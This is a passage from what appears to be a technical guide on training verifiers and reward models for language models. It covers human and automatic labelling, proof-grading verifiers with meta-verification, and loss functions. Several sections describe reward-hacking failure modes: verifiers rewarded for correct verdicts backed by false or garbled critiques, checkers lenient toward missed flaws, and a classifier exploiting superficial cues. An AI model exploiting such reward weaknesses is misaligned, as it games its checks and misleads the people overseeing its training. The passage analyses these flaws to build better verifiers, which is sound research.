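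Their comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The quote did support the answer in a sense, and the instructions had not covered slogans, satire or fiction. The format also made true answers hard to give, since few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. A rater who isn't allowed to search also can't discover that a quoted study failed to replicate, or that a quote leaves out an important qualification. Such a label is good evidence that an answer matches its source, but checking whether the answer is true requires looking beyond that source.

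### Finding the first wrong step

In mathematics, a person can often check a solution without any outside source. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label solutions that a policy built from GPT-4 wrote for MATH competition problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (valid but not advancing the solution) and stopped at the first negative step. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

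The labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method.

Reading a solution with an obvious mistake teaches the reward model little. The team therefore chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. It called these *convincing wrong-answer solutions*. Collection mostly ran in ten rounds:

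1. Sample many solutions to each problem from the policy.
2. Score them with the current reward model, and compare their final answers with the key.
3. Send people the highest-scoring solutions that have a wrong final answer.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.

Each highly scored solution with a wrong answer contains at least one wrong step that the reward model missed, unless the answer checker made a mistake. In the baker's problem, answer B subtracts 10 from 24 and gets 16. If the reward model scored B highly, a person would label it and mark the subtraction as wrong. Answer D would probably never reach a person, because it ends in the right number. The method concentrates human effort on errors that lead to wrong answers, and few of the selected solutions contain plausible mistakes that lead to right answers.

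The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more often than a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers. The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, where the model chose correctly among 100 answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models were trained on different solutions as well as different kinds of label, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human step labels.

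To separate the effect of step labels from the effect of choosing which solutions to label, Lightman and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Step labels still did better than whole-answer labels on the same solutions. Choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same result as choosing mostly convincing wrong answers. This figure is often useful for planning, but it comes from a machine labeller whose accuracy does not drop with fatigue or on subtle mistakes. With people, the gain could be smaller, since a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly may also convince them.

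Retraining the model that selects the solutions also did not improve results in these smaller experiments, and it was unstable for reasons the team could not find. The main project did retrain between rounds, but running it again without retraining was too expensive.

### Human gold and machine silver

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a modest number of human labels to guide a far larger number of machine labels. They built a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. The project shows what human labels can add to machine labelling, but it doesn't test sampling answers from one policy, because many models wrote the responses. The team had tried generating new responses to the collected prompts but found it too expensive at scale.

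Before anyone labelled a pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain, and they wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then followed a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and they had a language model run any code and check the result. They could consult language models on other matters, but could not leave the decision to them.

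The annotators' labels formed the *gold* set. Language models labelled the *silver* set, which was much larger and which the team used for training. The team then repeated three steps over eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. Look for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several language models label these new pairs, showing them similar gold pairs as examples. People also label more pairs and add them to the gold set.

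The number of similar pairs to look for depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the system retrieves eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieves

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

so a gold pair with p = 0.6 leads to four new pairs and one with p = 0.95 to a single pair. Lightman and colleagues sent the reward model's likely mistakes straight to people. Here, people's labels reveal where the mistakes are, and machines do most of the labelling around them.

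The eight rounds covered fewer than a million pairs. The remaining pairs went through a second stage without any people. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on human labels alone. The team kept a pair if the gold model agreed with the label that came with the dataset, and if either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage agreed too. In an experimental version, the team also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

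People later checked random samples of the results and agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Agreement was 71% and 60% when two older reward models were used as the filter, so the human labels evidently improved the filter a great deal. People still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels, and if that rate holds across the 26 million pairs, they would dispute the labels on more than three million.

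### How much the people added

Liu and colleagues tested what annotators needed in order to be useful. Starting from the same reward model, they added pairs that people had labelled under three sets of conditions:

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the machine-written description | 72.1 |
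| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 |

People who simply read two responses and picked one added only 0.4 points, which may be chance, since the three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. Most of the benefit came with the tools, but the full protocol introduced search, code execution and language models together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

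Filtering with language models worked less well without human guidance. In a single round, filtering with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. After all eight rounds, the score was 74.2 without human labels to guide the language models, 79.0 with them, and 72.2 with no filtering. When the team also reversed discarded labels, the gap widened, with scores of 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it.

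The labels in these benchmarks come mostly from automatic methods, so part of the gain could reflect agreement with machines. The team therefore also tested one of its finished models on a private set labelled by people. The model agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which would total around 100,000 labels at that pace. Each pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

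The team used the gold set both to decide where to look for new training pairs and to measure whether the reward model had improved. These uses conflict somewhat, because a reward model trained on pairs that resemble its mistakes on the gold set will tend to improve more on that set than elsewhere. Liu and colleagues kept another human-labelled set as a check, a sensible precaution for any team that uses its gold set this way.

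### Annotators who disagree

People often judge the same answers differently, as Ziegler and colleagues found with summaries and stories. Menick and colleagues asked 100 raters to judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 of them agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. In the Skywork project, people working without language-model tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the gold labels, which annotators produced with the help of such tools.

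Annotator errors make a good scorer look worse than it is. Suppose a scorer is wrong about 1% of answers, and a person checking it is independently wrong about 5%. They will disagree on

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059

or about 6% of answers, and most of those disagreements will be the person's mistakes. A team that took the human verdicts as true would estimate the scorer's error rate at six times its real value. A second careful look at the disputed answers removes most of this error, and it is cheap because there are only 59 of them in every 1,000.

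Teams usually deal with unreliable annotators by testing them. Menick and colleagues collected all their training comparisons from raters who had passed the 85% test. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement on 30 gold questions, then mixed 10 to 20 more gold questions into each round. They removed labellers whose work got much worse and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. Neither team measured how much the screening improved the labels, so it is unclear how much it contributed to their success.

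Screening raters also can't catch a mistake in the gold answers or a gap in the instructions. The raters who labelled GopherCite's training data had all passed the researchers' test. But that data did not cover cases like slogans and fiction, so the quality checks missed the problem that appeared on TruthfulQA.

A majority vote is the other common remedy. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right

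0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time. This works for slips of attention. It does nothing for mistakes that most people make, and for material that most labellers can't follow, such as a difficult proof, a vote can't replace an expert.

Human checks cannot settle disagreements that arise because there is no right answer. Liu and colleagues prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator could not decide. This makes the labels more consistent, but the reward model learns less about close calls. This matters less for a verifier, since most answers to a maths problem are either right or wrong.

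### Answers that look good

Annotators can also reward an answer for how it is written. Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite's answers with popular answers from Reddit and found that raters often based their preference on structure rather than content. One rater found it hard to choose between answers that gave much the same information in different words. Structure is a reasonable tiebreaker when the content is the same. But for this comparison the researchers also told raters that convincing answers were better, so a wrong answer could gain from sounding convincing.

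This evidence is weak, since the researchers were not testing the effect of polish and did not measure how often it led raters to prefer a wrong answer. Ziegler and colleagues observed something similar when their labellers preferred copied summaries, since those labellers also seem to have rewarded what was easy to see.

One remedy is to ask about correctness separately from preference, as in the "supported" question on GopherCite's rating form. Labelling each step goes further, because a labeller who has to approve every line can't approve a solution on its general appearance. Requiring annotators to search does something similar for factual claims, because they have to find out whether a claim is true before deciding how well the response reads.

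The Skywork models provide indirect evidence that careful labels help. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse response has the better style. An older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better response in 49% of these pairs, about the same as guessing. The new model of the same size reached 87%. It had far more training data as well as better labels, so the human protocol can explain only part of the improvement.

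### Seeing the machine's verdict first

Showing annotators the machine's label might save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from community discussions about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Only some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4.

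The share of GPT-4's tags that matched the majority's rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the interface displayed the suggestions. The annotators were also more confident in their work but no faster, although they spent part of their time on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. People working alone found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's tags found it in 19. Agreement rose too, with all five annotators unanimously accepting 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked alone and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. High agreement normally suggests that labels are reliable, but here it mostly reflected the shared suggestions.

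Showing annotators a scorer's verdicts can make an audit badly underestimate its error rate. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. If annotators accept half of a scorer's mistakes because they have seen its verdicts, an error rate of 10% will look like 5%.

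Tagging themes is subjective and the annotators were not experts, so some of the tags they adopted may have been good ones that they had missed. Labellers probably defer less on arithmetic, where they can redo the sum, but they may well still defer when a long solution is hard to follow.

The remedy is to collect the human judgement first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own initial choice. An expert then reviewed examples chosen mainly for disagreements. The model caught some clues that people had overlooked, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Only the initial choices are certain to be independent of the model, so a team can use them to measure the scorer's error rate and use the reviewed labels for training.

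The Skywork protocol was riskier. To save time, it had language models judge many of the objective pairs in advance and made their verdicts available to the annotators. The annotators still read the responses and made the final decision, but the crowdworkers in the tagging experiment were also free to make the final decision, so some of the gold labels may repeat the language models' mistakes. A search result or a program's output is safer to show than a verdict, because the annotator can check it against the answer.

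## Grading mathematical proofs, from expert marks to automatic labels

A proof problem usually states the conclusion in advance, so an invalid proof can end with the same line as a valid one. The scorer therefore has to judge the argument itself instead of checking a final answer against a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs. The team began with marks from mathematicians and ended with labels that came entirely from language models.

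### The expert marks

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team had it revise its work over several rounds. Mathematicians then marked a random sample of the proofs on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
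- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that relied on a result from a research paper without proving it could not get a 1.

Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts marked or how often they agreed. Other studies suggest that agreement is good but far from perfect. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of human-graded proofs, estimates that its graders are about 90% accurate when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. Grading on a finer scale is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues had two experts mark 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. The two marks were the same for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%.

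### Learning from the marks

DeepSeek's verifier is a language model that writes a critique of a proof and then gives the proof a mark. It started from a model that had undergone supervised training on examples of mathematical and coding reasoning. DeepSeek then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, using expert marks as targets and rewarding it for its critiques of the marked proofs.

If s is the expert's mark and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is

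R = F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where F is 1 if the critique follows the required format and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that gives it 0.5 earns half the reward, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

The simplest form of direct supervised training teaches a model to predict the mark from the text of the proof, without writing a critique. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a very small classifier this way, and it graded 75% of the test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus correctly. It probably did little mathematical reasoning, since a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes got 65% right. The rule worked because language models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with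 dashes.

On the same test set, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a judge with 8 billion parameters from 71% to 84%. That judge was much larger than the classifier, so the comparison doesn't show which way of using the marks is better.

Reinforcement learning can also reward attention to style. Mahdavi and colleagues used it to train a 30-billion-parameter model on the human marks. After training, 54% of the proofs the model accepted from a harder set were correct, up from 23%. On problems with known final answers, 63% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, barely up from 60%, and it accepted far fewer of the solutions that were right. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice missing justifications and to be stricter.

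A third option is to train on written critiques, but an expert's mark doesn't come with a full critique to imitate. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, had experts identify the first wrong step in each solution and briefly explain it. They then sampled critiques from several models, kept those that identified the same step as the expert, and used them for supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning. Matching the exact step is stronger evidence that a critique is sound than matching one of three marks.

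### Right mark, wrong reason

DeepSeek's first reward depends on the mark and the format, but not on whether the criticism is true. Consider this invented proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

*An odd number has the form 2a + 1. The sum is therefore (2a + 1) + (2a + 1) = 4a + 2, which is even.*

The proof uses the same a for both numbers, so it covers only the case in which they are equal. If the experts give it 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if it objects that 4a + 2 is not always even. That objection is false, since 4a + 2 is twice 2a + 1, but training will make such critiques more likely.

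Models often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 university-level proofs that experts had analysed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. The average drop across all the models was 12 percentage points.

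Rewarding only the verdict can also damage the critique's language. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to give a yes-or-no verdict, where a random guess earns the reward about half the time. Some critiques with repeated phrases or abrupt, unsupported conclusions ended in the right verdict by luck, and the reward reinforced them. In the failed runs the team inspected, the output often broke down within five to ten training steps after such critiques appeared. The team added a second model that cancelled the reward for garbled critiques but didn't check the mathematics.

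### Checking the critiques

Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call *meta-verification*. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained another model to predict those ratings. This checker looks at whether the flaws in a critique are real and whether they justify the mark. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are false, and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's new reward multiplies the old one by this rating:

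R = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × rating of the critique

For the proof about odd numbers, possible critiques would earn the following, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes:

| What the critique reports | Mark given | Reward for the mark | Rating of the critique | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers use the same a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4a + 2 is not always even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
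| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from a rule in the checker's instructions. If a critique reports no flaws, the checker must treat its analysis of errors as reasonable, even if the proof is obviously wrong. The checker therefore penalises false objections but not missed flaws. During this training the expert's mark makes up for that, because a verifier that misses a fatal flaw and gives a 1 still gets no reward. The protection is weaker for proofs that experts marked 0.5, where a verifier that reports no flaws gets half the reward but one that gives the right mark for a false reason gets none.

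After training with the second check, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is plausible, but the ratings came from the same checker whose ratings the verifier had been trained to raise. Some of the increase could therefore come from critiques that the checker rates higher but that are no more accurate. Critiques that report fewer doubtful flaws would also get higher ratings. Expert ratings of critiques from before and after the training could have settled this, but the team reports none.

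Kong and colleagues built a more dependable checker by having it compare each critique with the experts' written analysis of the proof. People agreed with its assessments 96.7% of the time. A verifier rewarded for its critiques as well as its verdicts rejected 72% of invalid proofs, compared with 67% for one rewarded only for its verdicts. The difference is fewer than five of the 94 proofs in the test, but it suggests that better reasons can lead to better verdicts, an effect DeepSeek did not find.

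### Labelling new proofs without experts

The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to critique its own work, because without that training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was

0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × reward for the self-critique

A policy that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's flaws and 0 if it calls the proof perfect.

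As the policy improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed labels for these new proofs. At first, experts marked them with the help of several machine critiques per proof. The team noticed that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that more critiques make it more likely that at least one finds a real flaw. It used both observations to automate the labelling:

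1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of the proof, each with a mark.
2. For every critique that reports a flaw, a model writes m checks. The critique is confirmed if most of them support it.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest mark are confirmed, the proof gets that mark as its label.
4. If none of the critiques is confirmed, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

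Suppose n is 4, m is 3 and k is 2:

| Marks in the four critiques | Supporting checks for each critique that reports a flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3, 2, 3 | label 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | label 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | discard or ask an expert |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | discard or ask an expert |

In the second row, the only objection fails its checks, so the proof gets full marks. A rule that required every critique to approve the proof would have rejected it. The last row shows a drawback of the rule. Three critiques report confirmed minor flaws, but the proof gets no label because a single critique is harsher and the rule counts only confirmed critiques with the lowest mark.

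### Where the labelling rule can fail

The right k depends on n, as another invented example shows. Suppose each critique has a 10% chance of finding the fatal flaw in a wrong proof and having it confirmed. For a correct proof, each critique has a 2% chance of reporting a false flaw that the checks confirm. If critiques are independent, every reported flaw leads to a mark of 0, and k stays at 2, the results are:

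| Critiques per proof | Wrong proofs labelled 1 | Wrong proofs labelled 0 | Correct proofs labelled 1 | Correct proofs labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 5% | 92% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 19% | 49% | 72% | 4% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 99% | 27% | 37% |

The remaining proofs get no automatic label. With four critiques, most wrong proofs pass as correct. With 64, almost none do, but more than a third of the correct proofs get a 0 because two false objections have so many chances to be confirmed. Raising k to 4 cuts the share of correct proofs that get a 0 to 4%, and 89% of the wrong proofs still get a 0. Shao and colleagues do not publish their values of n, m and k.

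More critiques help only if they don't all miss the same flaw. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that uses the same three-point scale. It accepts a proof only if two versions of its model give it full marks in all 16 judgments. To test this rule, the team collected 300 proofs, most of them difficult, and had a jury of three other models decide which were correct. The rule accepted 1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. The judgments had no second check to remove false objections, which may partly explain why the rule rejected so many correct proofs.

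The jury found flaws in two of the 25 proofs that the rule accepted. One had a minor technical gap, and the other was worthless because a counterexample disproved its conclusion. Both had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in another eight from a third version of the model. DeepSeek's rule would label such proofs 1 however many checks it used, because there would be no objections to check. The checker's leniency towards missed flaws matters here because no expert mark makes up for it.

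The jury can also miss flaws. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders gave two proofs from the Nvidia system one point out of seven each, although the system's own verifiers and the jury had both rated them higher.

### The evidence for the automatic labels

DeepSeek's automatic labels completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. As evidence of accuracy, Shao and colleagues report only that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks. They don't give the number of labels checked or the rate of agreement, so a reader can't estimate the error rates.

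The finished system provides indirect evidence about the quality of the labels. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, according to experts who graded its proofs. A verifier trained on very poor labels would probably not have supported such results. But the experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs from a long search, in which each proof received 64 critiques, so their marks are weak evidence of how often an ordinary training label was wrong.

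Yang and colleagues audited their automatic labels. They kept a proof only if three language models gave the same verdict in five judgments, then had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs, defined by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof. Only 18 groups passed, because in the other 12 even unanimous verdicts did not agree with people often enough. Agreement averaged 94.3% in the groups that passed, though this figure may be slightly too high because the team chose the groups by their audit results. The audit took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label all roughly 20,000 proofs by hand.

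A formal proof checker can provide labels that depend less on a language model's opinion. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, a language that lets a program check the logic. If a Lean step failed, the team labelled the matching ordinary-language step and all later ones incorrect, unless a second model attributed the failure to syntax.

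The "correct" labels were much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. A language model that audited a sample disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was sound and only its translation into Lean had failed. The team removed the types of error that were most often false alarms, but in the two largest types that remained, the auditor still judged 26 of 60 steps labelled wrong to be sound. DeepSeek's method can make the opposite mistake, labelling a wrong proof correct when all its critiques miss a flaw.

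### Learning to find flaws from a reference solution

DeepSeek needed experts to rate critiques before it could train a checker. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a method, STV, that needs no such ratings. It relies on the fact that a model can often find the mistake in a solution by comparing it with a correct one.

STV uses two copies of the same model. The student sees a problem and an attempted solution, and the teacher also sees a reference solution. The student writes a critique, and at each token training moves its probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. A second part of the training rewards the student for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt:

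total loss = difference from the teacher + λ × loss for the verdict

where λ sets the weight of the second part. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B as both policy and verifier. The verifier criticised a solution and the policy revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that the policy solved in some attempts, but in less than 20% of them, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with STV. The gain was larger on science questions that the policy had failed in every preliminary attempt, where accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

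Part of the benefit came from the critiques themselves. When the researchers always supplied the correct verdict on the maths problems, untrained critiques raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only telling the policy that its solution seemed wrong. STV critiques added another 3.2 points.

The other training methods did worse in the maths tests. Rewarding only the verdict helped slightly, and supervised training on the teacher's critiques did not help. A reward for critique quality, modelled on DeepSeek's second check, had little effect. But Wu and Raghunathan didn't have DeepSeek's checker and used GPT-5.2 instead, so they did not test a checker trained on expert ratings.

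They also tested STV only on problems with final answers, where an answer key supplies the correct verdict. For proofs, the second part of the training would still need labels from experts or an automatic method. The teacher might also mark a valid proof wrong for taking a different route from the reference. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions from their human labellers to avoid this kind of bias.

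STV doesn't eliminate false objections either. In one published example, about a watch that runs slow, the attempted solution calculated that 140 hours had passed. The trained verifier called this figure a mistake, then gave 140 hours as the correct value. The solution's final answer was wrong, so the verifier was right to reject it, but the policy would have learned nothing useful from that objection.

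## Training the first reward model on the labels

DeepSeek trained its proof verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the experts' marks. A first reward model more often starts with supervised training, in which every example has a target. The same labelled answers can supply four kinds of target: the mark on a single answer, the ranking of a correct answer above an incorrect one, the word "yes" or "no", or a written critique that ends in a verdict.

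### Single marks and pairs

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the baker's answers raw scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. To compare a raw score s with a mark, the model turns it into a probability that the answer is correct:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The *cross-entropy* loss is −log σ(s) if the mark is 1 and −log(1 − σ(s)) if it is 0, with natural logarithms. Bondarenko and colleagues used this loss for their phone verifier. For the four answers it gives:

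| Answer | Mark | Raw score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.61, and more than half of the total comes from B, a wrong answer that the model gives a 73% chance of being right.

The pairwise loss uses only the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. Its usual form is the *Bradley–Terry* loss, named after two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952:

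loss = −log σ(s_correct − s_incorrect)

| Pair | Difference in score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.05 |
| D over B | −1 | 1.31 |
| D over C | 1 | 0.31 |

The average is 0.50. The pair D over B has the largest loss, so the strongest correction in this batch trains the model to rank a meaningless sum above a sound plan with one slip. Cross-entropy also raises D's score. Changing the loss can't fix this, because the label itself is wrong. Wu and colleagues estimate that 7.0% of the solutions in one widely used training set, whose makers checked only the final answers, have faulty reasoning. That is far below the share found in small models' answers to grade-school problems, but in a large dataset it still means many thousands of examples like D.

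### Difficulty, ties and one-sided problems

Cross-entropy treats labels as meaning the same thing on every problem, so the model can lower its loss just by learning which problems are easy. Suppose a model gives every answer to a problem the same score. On a problem with 15 correct answers out of 16, its average loss is lowest, at 0.23, when it gives each answer a 0.94 probability of being correct. On the baker's problem, where half of the answers are correct, the lowest average loss is 0.69. Its pairwise loss would be 0.69 on every problem, which shows that it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

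The pairwise loss has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the differences between scores. If the half-trained model added 5 to all four scores, its pairwise loss would stay at 0.50, but its cross-entropy would rise to 2.51 because the model would now be confident that the wrong answers B and C are right. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small penalty on the average squared score to keep the scores near zero. In the example, that average is 1.5 for the original scores and 31.5 for the shifted ones. The penalty stops the scores from drifting, but a score of zero still doesn't correspond to a known chance of being correct.

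Unlike cross-entropy, pairwise training has to skip problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, which can discard much of the data. Montgomery and colleagues started with 32,000 maths problems and collected one answer to each from ten different models. They removed some problems that were too similar to test questions, along with every problem on which all ten models succeeded or all ten failed, and ended up training on 11,420 groups of answers.

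Ties need some care. A and D have the same mark, and cross-entropy pulls both towards a probability of 1. The pairwise loss never compares them, so the model is free to put either one first. Li and Zhu call this "tie-safe" and contrast it with ListMLE, a loss that requires a complete ranking and therefore has to place A and D in some arbitrary order. They trained the same small reward model with each of the three losses, and it chose among eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B:

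| Loss | GSM8K: correct choices | GSM8K: ranking | MATH-500: correct choices | MATH-500: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 85.9% | 0.72 | 66.9% | 0.62 |
| ListMLE | 84.6% | 0.69 | 66.7% | 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy | 83.9% | 0.69 | 66.6% | 0.59 |

The ranking columns give the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong answer to the same problem; random guessing would give 0.5. Pairwise training has a real but small advantage on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the differences in correct choices are smaller than the variation between training runs.

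A reward model can still give tied answers very different scores, which matters when a policy trains on those scores. One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues includes questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct colours. If the spread were larger than the gap, the policy would gain more from switching to the highest-scoring colour than from being correct.

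Training on pairs has a similar advantage with step labels. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with cross-entropy accepted 67% of the wrong steps in a test, and one trained with a pairwise loss accepted 62%. The paper attributes the difference to wrong steps often sharing most of their reasoning with the right ones. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the order is already correct, but cross-entropy keeps pushing the wrong step's score towards zero. The lower acceptance rate depends on the scores not drifting upwards as a whole, and both models still accepted most of the wrong steps.

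A pairwise loss is the natural first choice for best-of-N selection. If the system has to reject every candidate when all of them are wrong, its scores must be comparable across problems, which is a reason to keep cross-entropy or add it to the pairwise loss.

### Predicting a word

A language model can also give its verdict in words, like the yes-or-no verifier for coding agents. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after each solution and trained the model to continue with the right word. They named the method GenRM. The loss is the ordinary one for training a language model on text:

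loss = −log p("Yes") for a correct answer, or −log p("No") for an incorrect one

In use, the score is the probability of "Yes".

If the model puts all of its probability on those two words, this loss is the same as cross-entropy. The raw score is the difference between the scores of the two words, and the baker's answers again have an average loss of 0.61. If 10% of the probability goes to other words, the average loss rises to 0.72, and part of the training teaches the model to answer in the required form. Ties and one-sided problems work as they do with cross-entropy.

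It is therefore unsurprising that the yes-or-no version performed about the same as an ordinary scoring layer, or slightly better, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The word format has another benefit, which is that one model can learn to verify and to solve problems with the same loss:

total loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on writing correct solutions

Training the model to solve problems as well improved verification on grade-school maths when λ was 1/4, but too much of this training made verification worse. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they kept training their verifier to predict text.

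### Writing a critique before the verdict

The largest gains in *Generative Verifiers* came from having the model write out its checks before giving the verdict. The loss now covers every token of the critique as well as the last word:

loss = −[log p(v₁) + log p(v₂) + … + log p(v_T)] − log p(verdict)

where v₁ to v_T are the tokens of the critique and each probability depends on everything written before it. Suppose the critique of answer B is "24 − 10 is 14, not 16", which takes 12 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7. They contribute 4.28 to the loss. If the model then gives "No" a probability of 0.95, the verdict contributes 0.05, about 1% of the total.

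Almost all of the training signal therefore concerns the critique, and the model will imitate bad critiques as readily as good ones. Asking a model for critiques and keeping those with the right verdict is a weak filter, since a verdict can be right by luck. Zhang and colleagues produced better ones in four steps:

1. Sample 50 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and keep at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones.
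2. Ask the same model to criticise each solution while it can see another solution that reached the right answer.
3. Drop a solution unless more than half of its critiques agree with the answer checker.
4. From the remaining solutions, keep the critiques whose verdict is correct.

The third step catches some of the checker's errors. If most critiques of answer D object to adding trays to rolls, the step removes D from the training set, so the verifier isn't trained to justify that sum. The step would not remove critiques that share the checker's mistake. The verifier never receives the reference solution, in training or in use.

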